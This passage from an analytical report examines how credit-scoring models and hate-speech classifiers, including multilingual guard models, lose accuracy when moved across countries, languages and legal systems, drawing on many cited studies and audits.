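This is concept shift, because the same input corresponds to three different default rates even though no borrower has changed. Retraining on local outcomes would raise the middle country's prediction for clean files from 4% to the correct 5.8%. Retraining would not raise the AUROC above 0.60, because no method can rank people whose files are identical. A real scorecard has other fields that partly make up for the missing one, so the loss would usually be smaller.

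A clean test of this effect would keep the same borrowers and change only the credit register. Didkovskyi, Jean and colleagues (2024) come close in *Cross-Domain Behavioral Credit Modeling*. They trained a credit model on data from Experian, a private credit bureau, and tested it on data from the Bank of Italy. They consider the result a sign that the model could work across datasets. Both datasets probably describe Italian borrowers. If so, the institution changed while the population stayed nearly the same, which makes the transfer easier than one where the law also changes.

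Records can also change suddenly within one country. On 1 December 2025, Finnish lenders began reporting loans to sole traders, farmers and foresters, a group of about 360,000 people, as the Finnish Tax Administration announced in *New loan types to the Positive credit register starting in December* (2025). A farmer's recorded debt could have jumped that week without any new borrowing. A model trained on earlier data would probably have treated the jump as a warning sign.

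A country can also record a field but restrict its use. Finnish lenders could not use the register's data in business lending until 1 April 2026, according to the Finnish Tax Administration's *The register's data can now also be used in business lending* (2026).

### What counts as default

Lenders choose different cut-offs for default. The three-country card study set the cut-off at two months late, and the Bondora study set it at 90 days. At Nubank, Braithwaite and colleagues predicted whether a customer would be 65 days late six months after being scored.

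The choice matters a lot. Arráiz and colleagues followed small-business owners in Peru, and their figures for one set of borrowers, those whom two different screening methods had both accepted, give three default rates:

- After 12 months, 27.5% were in a class worse than "normal", which means more than 8 days late.
- At that same point, 12.5% were more than 90 days late.
- During the 12 months, 15.1% were more than 90 days late at some time.

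A lender that keeps its own payment dates can quickly recalculate its defaults under any of these definitions. Risk classes alone are not enough. Peru's "doubtful" class, for example, covers loans 61 to 120 days overdue, so a lender that receives only the class cannot tell which borrowers passed 90 days.

Whether a company is labeled as distressed can depend on its filing habits. *V4FinBench*, the benchmark of Central European firms, applies its test of financial distress only to a company's last available annual report. A firm that met all the conditions for distress in 2012 but kept filing reports and recovered counts as healthy. National rules and how strictly officials enforce them presumably affect how soon a failing firm stops filing. The benchmark's documentation warns against using it for claims about legal bankruptcy, or for live risk scoring without validation in the relevant jurisdiction.

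Bankruptcy law changes the outcome for consumers as well. An American can usually clear credit card debts within a few months through Chapter 7 bankruptcy, whereas a German debtor normally waits three years. The same overspending may therefore lead to a quick bankruptcy in one country and years of arrears in the other. People who file where relief is slow are probably in deeper trouble than people who file where it is fast, so a past bankruptcy, which is a common model input, would carry a different weight in each country.

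How a lender collects debts affects both whether borrowers default and whether their defaults are recorded. In Finland, a creditor can report a default to a credit information register only if the payment is at least 60 days overdue and the debtor has had 21 days' notice, according to Bondora's *When will information about my debt be reported to Suomen Asiakastieto?*. The loan contract must also have mentioned that defaults could be reported, and the creditor and debtor must not have agreed on a new payment plan. So a lender that reschedules debts early will have fewer defaults on file than a strict one, even if their borrowers are equally short of money.

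The speed of the courts similarly affects whether a missed payment becomes a 90-day default. It may never become one if a court can order deductions from the borrower's wages within weeks, but it often will if the case takes two years.

### Who is in the data at all

A migrant's credit history usually does not transfer to the new country. Suppose a shopkeeper with ten years of on-time payments in the Peruvian registry moves to Helsinki. The shopkeeper's Finnish credit extract would show any Finnish income and no loans, even if the shopkeeper still owes money in Lima. Someone who left Peru to escape their debts would have the same extract. Adding more migrants to the training data would teach a model the average risk of newcomers, but the model still could not distinguish between these two people.

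In a survey of lenders in 19 countries, Snyder found that they considered a borrower's record with their own institution the most predictive data they had. A lender new to a country has no such records and has to rely on the local credit register.

Credit files may contain little information even where coverage looks complete. In the Peruvian study, every applicant had a bureau score, but about 24% had never had a formal loan when they applied.

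### Phone records instead of credit files

In the clearest published tests, models built on phone data performed badly when moved between countries, though they predicted wealth or the use of mobile money, not repayment. Phone data looks like a substitute for missing registers because operators everywhere keep similar records of who called whom, when, for how long and through which tower. Lenders in Kenya have scored borrowers on their use of mobile money since 2012.

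Blumenstock's *Estimating Economic Characteristics with Phone Data* used surveys of 856 phone subscribers in Rwanda in 2009 and 1,234 in Afghanistan in 2015. Blumenstock combined their answers about possessions and housing into a wealth index, then used a model to predict the index from about 350 measures of each person's phone use over two months.

The model had an R² of 0.33 when trained and tested in Rwanda, meaning its predictions accounted for a third of the variation in wealth. A model built the same way did about as well when trained and tested in Afghanistan. But the Rwandan model had an R² of only 0.05 on Afghans, and the Afghan model had an R² of only 0.07 on Rwandans.

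One possible reason is the "missed call", in which a person rings and hangs up so that the other will call back and pay. In many countries, the person who calls back is probably the richer of the two, but elsewhere the custom doesn't exist. Blumenstock suspects that differences like this may fundamentally limit how well a model trained in one country works in another.

The cause of the collapse is uncertain, because the two samples also differed in ways that have little to do with custom. The Rwandan network covered about 10% of the population in 2009, while around 70% of Afghans had phones by the time of their survey. The Afghan respondents were male heads of household in two provinces. Blumenstock also let the weights in the wealth index differ between the countries, so the two models predicted slightly different measures of wealth.

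In *Machine Learning Across Cultures*, Khan and Blumenstock (2016) used ten days of phone records to predict who would use mobile money over the next three months in Ghana, Pakistan and Zambia. The model trained in Ghana did quite poorly in the other two countries. Even when trained on local data, the method beat a simple baseline by only 18% in Pakistan, compared with 55% in Ghana.

Khan and Blumenstock suspect that shopkeepers are part of the reason. Pakistani retailers commonly use mobile money to top up customers' phones for them, so a transaction there is weaker evidence that the customer uses the service. Using phone data may avoid the need for a credit register, but the meaning of phone records also depends on local practice.

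In the latest work, *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model in each of four countries instead of moving models between them. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.20 in Afghanistan, 0.42 in Malawi, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire and 0.59 in Togo. Differences between the samples explain some of this variation, since the Afghan sample came from rural households in a single province and the Togolese sample from the whole country.

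The correlations for income, which a lender would most like to know, were between −0.01 and 0.03. About 1,000 local respondents were enough for a reasonably accurate model of wealth. Surveying that many people is cheap for a bank, but a lender would need repayment outcomes, which take much longer to collect than survey answers.

Speakman's *Three Population Covariate Shift for Mobile Phone-based Credit Scoring* addresses the harder problem of launching a phone-based score in a new market with no repayment data. As its title indicates, the paper treats the move as covariate shift, which assumes that people who use their phones alike are equally likely to repay in both markets. The missed-call and shopkeeper examples are reasons to doubt that assumption.

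### A personality test exported from Africa to Peru

The study by Arráiz and colleagues is a rare test of a credit model on borrowers from a country absent from its training data. The Entrepreneurial Finance Lab (EFL) scores applicants on a questionnaire about personality, intelligence and honesty. Peru's fifth-largest bank tried it on 1,993 small-business owners between March 2012 and August 2013, for loans averaging $3,855. The scores initially came from a model EFL had built on pooled data from several African countries.

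The bank offered a loan to anyone who passed either the EFL test or its usual credit screening, so the researchers could see how people repaid when one method accepted them and the other rejected them. The table shows the share of borrowers who were more than 90 days late at some point in the following year.

| | Had borrowed before | No formal loans before |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both | 14.5% | 20.7% |
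| Passed usual screening, failed EFL | 23.1% | 20.0% |
| Passed usual screening, any EFL result | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| Failed usual screening, passed EFL | 43.7% | 16.6% |

Among applicants who had borrowed before, the EFL test identified riskier ones whom the usual screening had missed. It could not replace credit history, because applicants who passed only the EFL test did far worse than the rest.

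Arráiz and colleagues also conclude that the test lets a bank lend to people without a credit history whom it would otherwise reject, at no extra risk. I consider that unproven because the 16.6% comes from only 16 borrowers, and its difference from the 20.2% above it could be anywhere from 26 points lower to 18 points higher.

Once the bank had enough Peruvian results, EFL adapted the model to give them more weight and rescored the same applicants. The adapted scores better identified the riskier borrowers among those the bank had accepted. That improvement may be overstated if EFL rescored people whose repayments it had used to adapt the model.

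The questionnaire also solved only half of the records problem, because the outcomes still came from Peru's public registry. Among people who had borrowed before, those who failed the EFL test were 8.6 percentage points more likely to fall 90 days behind on payments during the year, but only 3.7 points more likely to end the year in a class worse than "normal", a difference that could easily be due to chance. A bank that defined default by the second outcome might have dropped the test.

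Other evidence comes from researchers closer to the industry. Fine, whose listed affiliation is Innovative Assessments, found in *An Empirical Look at Psychometric Based Credit Scoring* (2021) that adding a psychometric score to traditional credit scores improved prediction in three "diverse geographies". Together with Fine's later results from five Latin American countries, this suggests that personality questions stay predictive across countries better than phone habits do. Neither study compares an imported test with one built locally.

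### Is institutional shift harder to repair than demographic shift?

There is a good argument that it is. If a model has seen too few young people or too few Ghanaians, its developer can collect data on more of them. If a country's register doesn't keep late payments, more files from that country will all lack the same field. In symbols, let $x$ be the fields that both countries record and $z$ the field that only the home country records. The best that any model can do abroad is to predict

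$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\,p(z \mid x)$$

Without $z$, the model can at best learn an average over people whose $z$ differs, however much data it has. The three-country card study is consistent with this, since in Germany missing variables reduced performance far more than shared weights did.

But this argument is about missing fields, which can also matter in demographic shift, as education did between West Virginia and Maryland. And some institutional shifts are easy to fix. A lender can convert after-tax income with a formula, or recount defaults at 90 days instead of 30. Both are easier than collecting enough photos of a small minority to test a face matcher.

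Governments can create missing fields, as Finland did, but Estonia's lenders will wait about three years after the act for the register. A lender can also use its own customers' transactions. At Nubank, Braithwaite and colleagues found that their model made many hand-built transaction features redundant, and that they could remove 90% of those without any loss. The lender would still have to retrain the model locally, as in Nubank's other markets.

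Lenders can reply that a country indicator and some recalibration account for most of the difference. The evidence supports this for the overall level of risk. In the Danish central bank study, country terms removed most of the error in required capital for French, Italian and Spanish firms.

Adding the customer's country or recalibrating the model helps much less with ranking customers than with calibration. By a rough comparison, adding the country in Kartsidze's nine-country data closed only about a third of the AUROC gap between the shared model and the national ones. In the country with no late payments on file, recalibration would correct everyone's prediction from 4% to 7.2% but leave the AUROC at 0.50.

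A developer can go further and let every weight vary by country, but that amounts to building a separate model for each country and requires local outcome data. I think recalibration is enough for a lender setting aside reserves, but not for one deciding which applicants to refuse.

### When one group defaults more abroad

Suppose that 6% of a lender's self-employed customers default at home and 12% default abroad. Self-employed people abroad may be worse off, the other country may classify late loans as defaults sooner, or the lender may be worse at collecting debts there. Any of these could produce the same 12% rate.

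| Self-employed borrowers | Home | Different people | Different definition | Weaker collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss a payment | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Still behind after 30 days | 12% | 24% | 12% | 12% |
| Still behind after 90 days | 6% | 12% | 6% | 12% |
| Days late that count as default | 90 | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| Reported default rate | 6% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

The lender needs payment dates to tell whether the gap comes from the definition, collection or the population. If the gap disappears when the lender applies one definition in both countries, the definition was the cause. If the same share of people miss a payment but fewer of them catch up later, the cause is probably collection. If more people miss payments from the beginning, the cause is probably a difference in the population.

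That last inference can fail, because borrowers who know that a lender can't pursue them may not bother to pay. The lender can estimate this effect when the law changes. Suppose a country speeds up its small-claims courts, and the lender looks only at loans it made before anyone expected the reform, so the reform can't have changed who borrowed. If the default rate on those loans falls from 12% to 7% while the rate for a similar group outside the reform stays flat, collection accounts for five of the six extra points.

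It is also useful to compare how one person repays two debts. Someone who pays a local bank but not a foreign lender in the same month has some money and is choosing whom to pay. This comparison requires a record of each loan and its lender. Peru's registry reports a borrower's longest delay across all lenders, and Finland's extract hides the lenders' names, so a supervisor would probably have to make the comparison.

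What the lender should fix depends on why the model predicts higher risk for self-employed borrowers. If they are poorer, the prediction is correct. If the problem is how the lender collects payments, the prediction is accurate only for this lender, and a local bank that bought the model would turn away self-employed people who would have repaid it.

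## Content moderation in languages with little training data

A hate speech classifier can fail across a whole language without the social media company noticing, because the company usually learns nothing about hateful posts that the classifier missed and nobody reported. Researchers who labeled posts by hand have found that classifiers miss most hate speech in some languages, such as Afan Oromo in Ethiopia. Classifiers also do badly on ordinary English posts. Published test scores tend to make classifiers look better than they are, because hateful posts are much more common in test sets than on real platforms.

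### From a score to a removal

A moderation classifier is usually a neural network trained on posts that people have labeled, for example as hateful or harmless. It scores each new post, and the company sets thresholds for what happens at each score. The software might remove every post that scores above 0.95, send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, and leave the rest up unless users report them. Lowering the 0.7 threshold catches more hateful posts but takes more of the reviewers' time, and it helps only if they can read the language.

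### Carrying English over to other languages

Developers rarely have enough labeled posts in a language like Amharic to train a classifier from scratch, so they start with a model trained on unlabeled text in many languages, often by learning to fill in missing words. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, even across languages. In *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, Nicholas and Bhatia give the example of a model whose training data lacks the Turkish words for "rain" and "umbrella". The model can still connect the two words if it can link each to its English counterpart.

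The developers then train the network further on labeled posts, most of them in English, so that it learns which vectors go with hate. A hateful Turkish post should get a vector close to those of hateful English posts, and therefore a high score, even though the network has seen no labeled Turkish. *CREST* (2025) relies on this transfer between languages. It sorts 100 languages into clusters, translates labeled safety data into 13 well-resourced languages from those clusters, and trains one classifier to cover all 100.

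Using a multilingual model to moderate posts in a new language treats the change as covariate shift. The posts look different, but two posts with the same vector are assumed to deserve the same label. That assumption fails when a word has other associations in its own language. Nicholas and Bhatia give the example of the Basque word for "dove", which people often use as a homophobic insult, whereas a model that has learned English associations would link doves with peace.

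Other failures happen earlier, when the software cuts the text into pieces. For Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, 22 specialists in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua described where their tools break. Most models split words into fragments that are frequent in the training text. The Quechua word *rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", has three meaningful parts, and a splitter tuned mostly on English may cut across them. A Quechua linguist told the researchers that a splitter that follows the grammar worked significantly better. Some pipelines also trim words to their roots, and one of them reduced a Tamil word common in sexual harassment to a root meaning "sprout", so the classifier ignored it. (Modern networks don't need this trimming step, but they still split words.)

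People also mix languages and scripts. Tamil speakers often write in a mixture of Tamil and English, which language-identification software confuses with Kannada-English or Telugu-English. The software often mistakes romanized text for English. A misidentified post may go to the wrong classifier or reviewer. Differences between dialects also cause errors. According to Nicholas and Bhatia, Palestinian activists have said that platforms removed their posts because of a word that another Arabic-speaking community associates with a terrorist group.

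A company can avoid some of the problems of moderating languages with little training data by translating posts into English first, but translation introduces its own errors. A leaked document showed that Facebook ran borderline posts through Google Translate so that English-speaking reviewers could judge them. In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, Lien and Vishwanath took four Mandarin posts from that document and asked 88 Mandarin speakers in Taiwan whether each broke the rules. They showed Facebook's English translations to 175 people in the United States. One post meaning "go die" had been translated as "Monkey". Mandarin readers were more likely to object to three of the posts, though one of those differences could have been due to chance. English readers were more likely to object to the fourth, which had been translated as "Die loyal fans".

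Four posts is a small sample, and people in Taiwan and the United States might have disagreed even about a perfect translation. The researchers had accurate translations but did not show them to anyone, so the survey can't separate the effect of translation from other differences between the two groups, though the "monkey" case is clear enough on its own.

### Why rare hate makes precision collapse

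Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024), in *NaijaHate*, labeled 30,000 random tweets by users in Nigeria and found that about 0.16% were hateful. In existing English hate speech datasets, the share is 31%. Rarity lowers precision, as the earlier example of one filter in two countries showed, and a gap this large can ruin it. Let $\pi$ be the share of posts that are hateful, $r$ the recall, and $f$ the share of harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flags. Then

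$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this to a classifier with 80% recall that wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts.

| Share of posts that are hateful | Hateful posts flagged, per 100,000 posts | Harmless posts flagged, per 100,000 posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% (English datasets) | 24,800 | 1,380 | 95% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 1,800 | 82% |
| 0.5% | 400 | 1,990 | 17% |
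| 0.16% (Nigerian tweets) | 128 | 1,997 | 6% |

To regain 82% precision where 0.5% of posts are hateful, the classifier would have to cut the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags by a factor of 22, to 0.09%, without losing any recall.

Curated test sets also overstate classifiers' performance because their hateful posts are easier to spot. Researchers usually search for keywords to find enough hateful examples. In the Nigerian project, over 92% of the hateful tweets in the keyword-based sample contained at least one of the chosen words, compared with about 6% of those in the random sample. A classifier that had learned little more than the keywords would score very well on the first sample and miss nearly all the hateful tweets in the second.

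Tonneau and colleagues measured the combined effect with average precision, which is the mean of the precision at each hateful post when all posts are ranked from highest score to lowest. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores roughly the share of posts that are hateful. A classifier trained on American posts scored 84% on other posts from the same dataset and 0.6% on the random Nigerian tweets.

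Rarity probably explains much of that fall, but the country the training data came from matters too. When the researchers trained the same starting network on about 4,000 labeled Nigerian tweets, it reached 22.5% on the same random tweets, and their best models reached about 34%. The American-trained classifier gave very high scores to tweets containing a Hausa greeting that means "How are you?", because one word in the greeting is spelled like an antisemitic slur. The random sample contains only 49 hateful tweets, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the gap between 0.6% and 22.5% is too large to be noise.

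### HateDay: one day of tweets in eight languages

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the method to much of the world in *HATEDAY*. They started from all 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022 and drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where most tweets are in English. Three people labeled each of the 240,000 tweets.

The researchers tested openly available classifiers, two small language models, and Perspective API, Google's free tool for scoring toxic comments. The table shows the average precision of whichever tool did best on the random tweets, and the same tool's result on existing research datasets.

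| | Research datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| German | 64.3% | 19.3% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| English | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| Turkish | 31.4% | 6.5% |
| India | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| Nigeria | 65.7% | 30.9% |
| United States | 58.9% | 12.3% |
| Kenya | 31.6% | 9.1% |

The best tools averaged 23.1% in the five European languages and 9.3% in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. However, they scored no better in English than in Arabic, even though English has by far the most labeled data. They also scored far higher in India than in the United States.

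Some of this difference comes from the measure. About 1.7% of the Indian tweets were hateful, compared with 0.2% of the Kenyan ones, so even a random ranking would score higher in India. The best tool scores about 25 times better than chance in India and nearly 60 times better in Kenya. Although the Kenyan figure is based on only 31 hateful tweets, it is a reason not to read the table as a ranking of how well the tools separate hateful tweets from harmless ones.

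Tonneau and colleagues offer another explanation, that research datasets cover the wrong kinds of hate. Political hate makes up 66% of hateful German tweets and is also common in English ones, but researchers have collected few examples of it. Across the 12 samples, average precision was higher when the groups covered by the datasets more closely matched the groups people attack (a correlation of 0.76), but it did not rise significantly with the amount of labeled data. Twelve samples are too few to settle the matter, especially since the rarity of hate also affects the scores. Still, buying more labeled posts of the usual kind might not help a platform much.

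The other big problem is that tools mistake ordinary rudeness for hate speech. On average, 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets were offensive but not hateful, such as insults that didn't attack anyone's religion or sex. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, so a tool that confuses the two mostly flags tweets that aren't hateful.

No tool reached 50% precision and 50% recall together in any sample, so Tonneau and colleagues advise against removing posts automatically with these tools. They estimated what it would take to have people check the highest-scoring tweets instead:

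- Reviewing 1% of a day's tweets would catch 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples.
- Reviewing 10% would catch 70% to 90% in most, but only 40% in Turkish.
- That 10% would be 19,300 tweets a day in Kenya and 5.1 million in English.

At 30 seconds per tweet, the Kenyan workload would fill about 20 eight-hour shifts a day and the English one about 5,300. A large company could afford the Kenyan reviewers if it can find people who know the languages. Platforms can probably do better than these estimates because they have private models, account histories and user reports, none of which outsiders can test. The study also covers only text from one platform on one day.

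### The audit of Amharic and Afan Oromo

For languages that HateDay left out, the evidence comes from smaller, curated sets. *From Detection to Counterspeech* (Chala, 2026) tested three classifiers on 470 Amharic and 368 Afan Oromo posts from Facebook, X and TikTok. The first, Perspective API, supports neither language and rejected every post, so Chala also gave it human translations into English. It returned scores for 82% of the translations. The second was AfroXLMR, a multilingual model adapted to African languages, which Chala trained on labeled Amharic posts. The third was mBERT, a model built for Amharic alone.

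| Classifier | Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, on translations | Amharic | 100% | 11% |
| Perspective API, on translations | Afan Oromo | 100% | 9% |
| AfroXLMR | Amharic | 91% | 64% |
| AfroXLMR | Afan Oromo | 94% | 17% |
| Amharic mBERT | Amharic | 86% | 56% |

AfroXLMR missed 36% of the hateful posts in Amharic and 83% in Afan Oromo. Chala attributes the worse result in Afan Oromo to a lack of training data. This is the most likely cause, but the languages also use different scripts and the posts were different, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training data from those differences. Local training did not guarantee good results either. The Amharic model's F1 score was 0.68 in this test, although its developers had reported 0.92 on data similar to its training set.

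Chala concludes that the tools mostly err by missing hate and seldom flag harmless posts. The audit supports the first claim, at least for posts like these. The second depends on the mix of posts. Of the 838 posts, 597 were hateful, so there were few harmless ones to flag. AfroXLMR wrongly flagged 20 of the 139 harmless Amharic posts, or 14%. At that rate, on a platform where 0.5% of posts are hateful, only about 2% of the posts it flagged would be hateful, compared with 91% in the audit. The real rate of wrong flags would presumably be lower, because the harmless posts in the audit came largely from political arguments, but it would have to be far lower before automatic removal made sense.

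Of those 20 wrongly flagged posts, 17 were counterspeech, meaning posts that answer or condemn hate. In Chala's interviews, Ethiopians who do counterspeech unpaid described avoiding certain phrases because they expected the software to penalize them.

### What newer language models change

HateDay tested two small language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, and both did worse than the specialized classifiers almost everywhere. Today's models are much stronger. The most detailed recent public test results by language are for guard models, which are language models trained to label a chatbot's inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe.

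Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested three guard models, a keyword list and a toxicity classifier on sentences in 11 languages that native speakers wrote or checked. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software. The sentences included hateful ones without slurs and harmless ones that resembled hate, for example because they quoted it in order to object. The table gives results for the two larger guard models, Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard.

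| | English | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard: harmless sentences flagged | 26% | 31% | 29% | 20% |
| Qwen3Guard: hateful sentences missed | 9% | 9% | 63% | 77% |
| PolyGuard: harmless sentences flagged | 61% | 64% | 69% | 57% |
| PolyGuard: hateful sentences missed | 1% | 4% | 16% | 40% |
| AUROC, Qwen3Guard | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| AUROC, PolyGuard | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
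| Individual native speakers, equivalent score | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

In Arabic and romanized Hindi, both models rank the sentences little better than chance, while native speakers rarely make mistakes. PolyGuard has a higher catch rate in these languages mostly because it tends to flag everything. Moving from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8B version raised the average AUROC from 0.65 to 0.81 in the other nine languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and not at all in romanized Hindi. The larger model therefore widened the gap between languages. The test sentences are deliberately difficult, and guard models are not designed to moderate social media, so error rates on everyday posts would be different.

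Tests on chatbot conversations, which these models are meant to moderate, show the same pattern, but milder. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a test across 17 languages found a miss rate of 22.2% for Hindi and 4.6% for English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, reports that every family of models did best in English, with F1 scores as high as 98.6.

Older guard models err mostly by missing unsafe content. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard 3 had about 95% precision on two multilingual sets of prompts, but its recall was 58% on one and 29% on the other. A model that flags little can easily have high precision and a low false positive rate, so *BabelSafe* (2026), another benchmark, highlights low false positive rates only for models that catch at least half the unsafe content.

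Local training data can close most of the gap. *IndicGuard* (2026) presents a dataset for Indian languages and a model that had an F1 score of 0.891 for English prompts and an average of 0.879 for prompts in ten Indian languages. But PolyGuard did badly on Arabic and Hindi in Sabadin and colleagues' test, even though both are among its 17 training languages. Its Hindi training text may have been in the Devanagari script, which would make romanized Hindi almost a new language to it. All of these tests use selected examples, so they don't measure precision on an ordinary day's posts.

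### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram

The fullest outside review of a platform's own moderation system covers Meta's handling of posts during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Meta hired BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, after the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on posts, asked for an independent examination. BSR's September 2022 report drew on internal data, staff interviews and individual cases.

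BSR found wrongful removals and missed violations in both Arabic and Hebrew. Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user, while Hebrew content that broke the rules was more likely to stay up. The company had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff shortly before the crisis. BSR suspected that the Arabic classifier made more errors on Palestinian Arabic, and that posts went to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. Its other explanations didn't involve language models. One was that Meta's rules incorporate American legal obligations about designated terrorist groups, which makes Arabic posts more likely to be scrutinized.

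Wrong removals did lasting damage because each one could add a strike that made the user's later posts harder to find, and strikes stayed unless the user appealed. The worst known mistake was made by an outsourced employee, who copied a list of terms from the US Treasury into a block list. As a result, Instagram and Facebook searches stopped showing the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque.

BSR published no error rates, explaining that nobody knew how much content actually broke the rules in each country, so it could not say how much should have been removed. According to Lien and Vishwanath, a leaked internal document put the error rate of Facebook's algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic at 77%. If that is the share of flagged posts that were harmless, the classifier need not be terrible, since the one in the rarity table would have the same error rate where about 0.7% of posts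 break the rules. Its flags would still be a terrible basis for removing posts, because most of the posts removed would be harmless.

In reply, Meta's *Due Diligence on Israel and Palestine* emphasized practices that BSR had praised, such as a special operations center with native speakers of Arabic and Hebrew. Of BSR's 21 recommendations, Meta promised in 2022 to carry out ten in full and four in part, said it would study six, and declined one. In its final update, in December 2025, Meta (2025) counted 16 as fully implemented, one as still in progress, and four as closed without further action. The 16 include four that Meta says it was already doing before the review.

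In November 2024, Meta began sending Arabic posts to the reviewers most likely to understand the dialect. The company says it expects fewer errors as a result, but its update gives no before-and-after figures. Meta also dropped the idea of tracking the prevalence of hate against particular groups, citing limited resources. Without that data, no one, including the company, can calculate how much antisemitic or anti-Muslim content Meta's classifiers miss.

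### Where things stand at the end of 2026

Platforms are handing more of the work to language models. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced systems that cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. Meta says it switches only after a new system has consistently beaten the existing ones in tests, and that people still make the most consequential decisions. The successes cited in the announcement involve scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation. The announcement gives no results for individual languages or for hate speech. On the same day, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would cut back on the contractors who review posts.

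The claim of 98% could be true and mean little, as PolyGuard's Arabic results show. But human review was no gold standard either. Chamisa (2026), in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*, recounts the experience of a TikTok moderator in Kenya who spoke Amharic and had to judge videos in languages such as Luo and Kikuyu. Unless the images looked wrong, he left a video up if nobody had reported it and took it down if many people had. Some of Chala's interviewees in Ethiopia said that political rivals report each other's posts in bulk, which would defeat a rule like that. TikTok says it is constantly expanding its language coverage, but it declined to say which African languages its software covers. (Chamisa sells moderation tools for African languages.)

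A language model that handled Luo even moderately well might moderate Luo videos better than a reviewer who can't understand the language. Testing that would take a random sample of Luo videos and a few Luo speakers to label them, which Meta or TikTok could easily afford. Such comparisons will soon be harder for outsiders because Perspective API, the best tool in seven of HateDay's eight languages, will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

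## Content moderation where countries disagree on what is hateful

People in two countries who share a language can read the same post and disagree about whether it is hateful. This is a clear example of concept shift, and even a classifier that understood every language perfectly would face this disagreement. Judgments can differ because people interpret the post differently, because laws differ, or because a platform has its own rules.

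### The same posts in five countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) presents CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts, each labeled by people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. The researchers took 980 posts from an existing, mostly American dataset. They collected the other 600 from Reddit and YouTube, 150 for each country except the United States, by searching for words that local people had named as hateful. Five people per country judged each post after reading the same United Nations definition of hate speech, and the majority set the country's label.

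*Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) did much the same with 300 memes, translating the captions so that people in five countries could judge the memes in their own languages.

| | CREHate (posts) | Multi3Hate (memes) |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa, US | China, Germany, India, Mexico, US |
| All five countries gave the same label | 56% | 44% |
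| Average agreement between two countries | 79% | 74% |
| Agreement between two random panels of mixed nationality | 81% | 79% |
| Closest pair | Australia and Britain, 84% | US and Germany, 78% |
| Most distant pair | Singapore and South Africa, 74% | US and India, 67% |

Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random panels of five from all 25 judgments of a post, ignoring country, and these panels agreed only 81% of the time. Much of the disagreement between countries would therefore appear between any two small groups of people. Nationality adds about two percentage points of disagreement on average in CREHate and five in Multi3Hate, and much more for the most distant pairs of countries. These are probably underestimates, because the mixed panels contain national differences too. *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025), which reuses the CREHate labels, found that Singaporeans agreed with each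 other less often than with Americans.

Lee and colleagues looked for the cause of disagreement in 400 of the 692 disputed posts. They attributed 44.3% to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjectivity, such as personal bias on divisive topics or different attitudes to swearing. Other posts lacked context that an outsider would need. Two of the researchers assigned these causes without asking the people who had labeled the posts, so the percentages are informed guesses.

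Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) found the same mixture of national and individual differences in a wider study, *D3CODE*. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, how offensive 4,554 English comments were. The regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, gender identity or sexual orientation. One commenter asked whether majority support for things like abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most raters in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American groups found this comment offensive, and most in the other four regions did not.

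Agreement within each region was low, partly because the researchers picked many comments likely to divide people. North Americans agreed with each other 1.31 times as much as with outsiders, but raters from the region around China agreed with each other no more than with outsiders (a ratio of 1.00). Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania were the most likely to say they did not understand a comment (about 6% of the time, against 2% to 4% elsewhere). It seems unlikely that people in mostly English-speaking regions understood English comments least. Raters elsewhere may have guessed, in which case some of the measured cultural difference reflects how willing raters were to admit confusion.

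### Which country the models match

A model that ignores the country has to give each post one answer, and the best it can do is side with the majority of countries. In CREHate, all five countries agree on 56.2% of posts, four agree on 25.5%, and three agree on the remaining 18.3%. The highest average accuracy that any such model can reach is therefore

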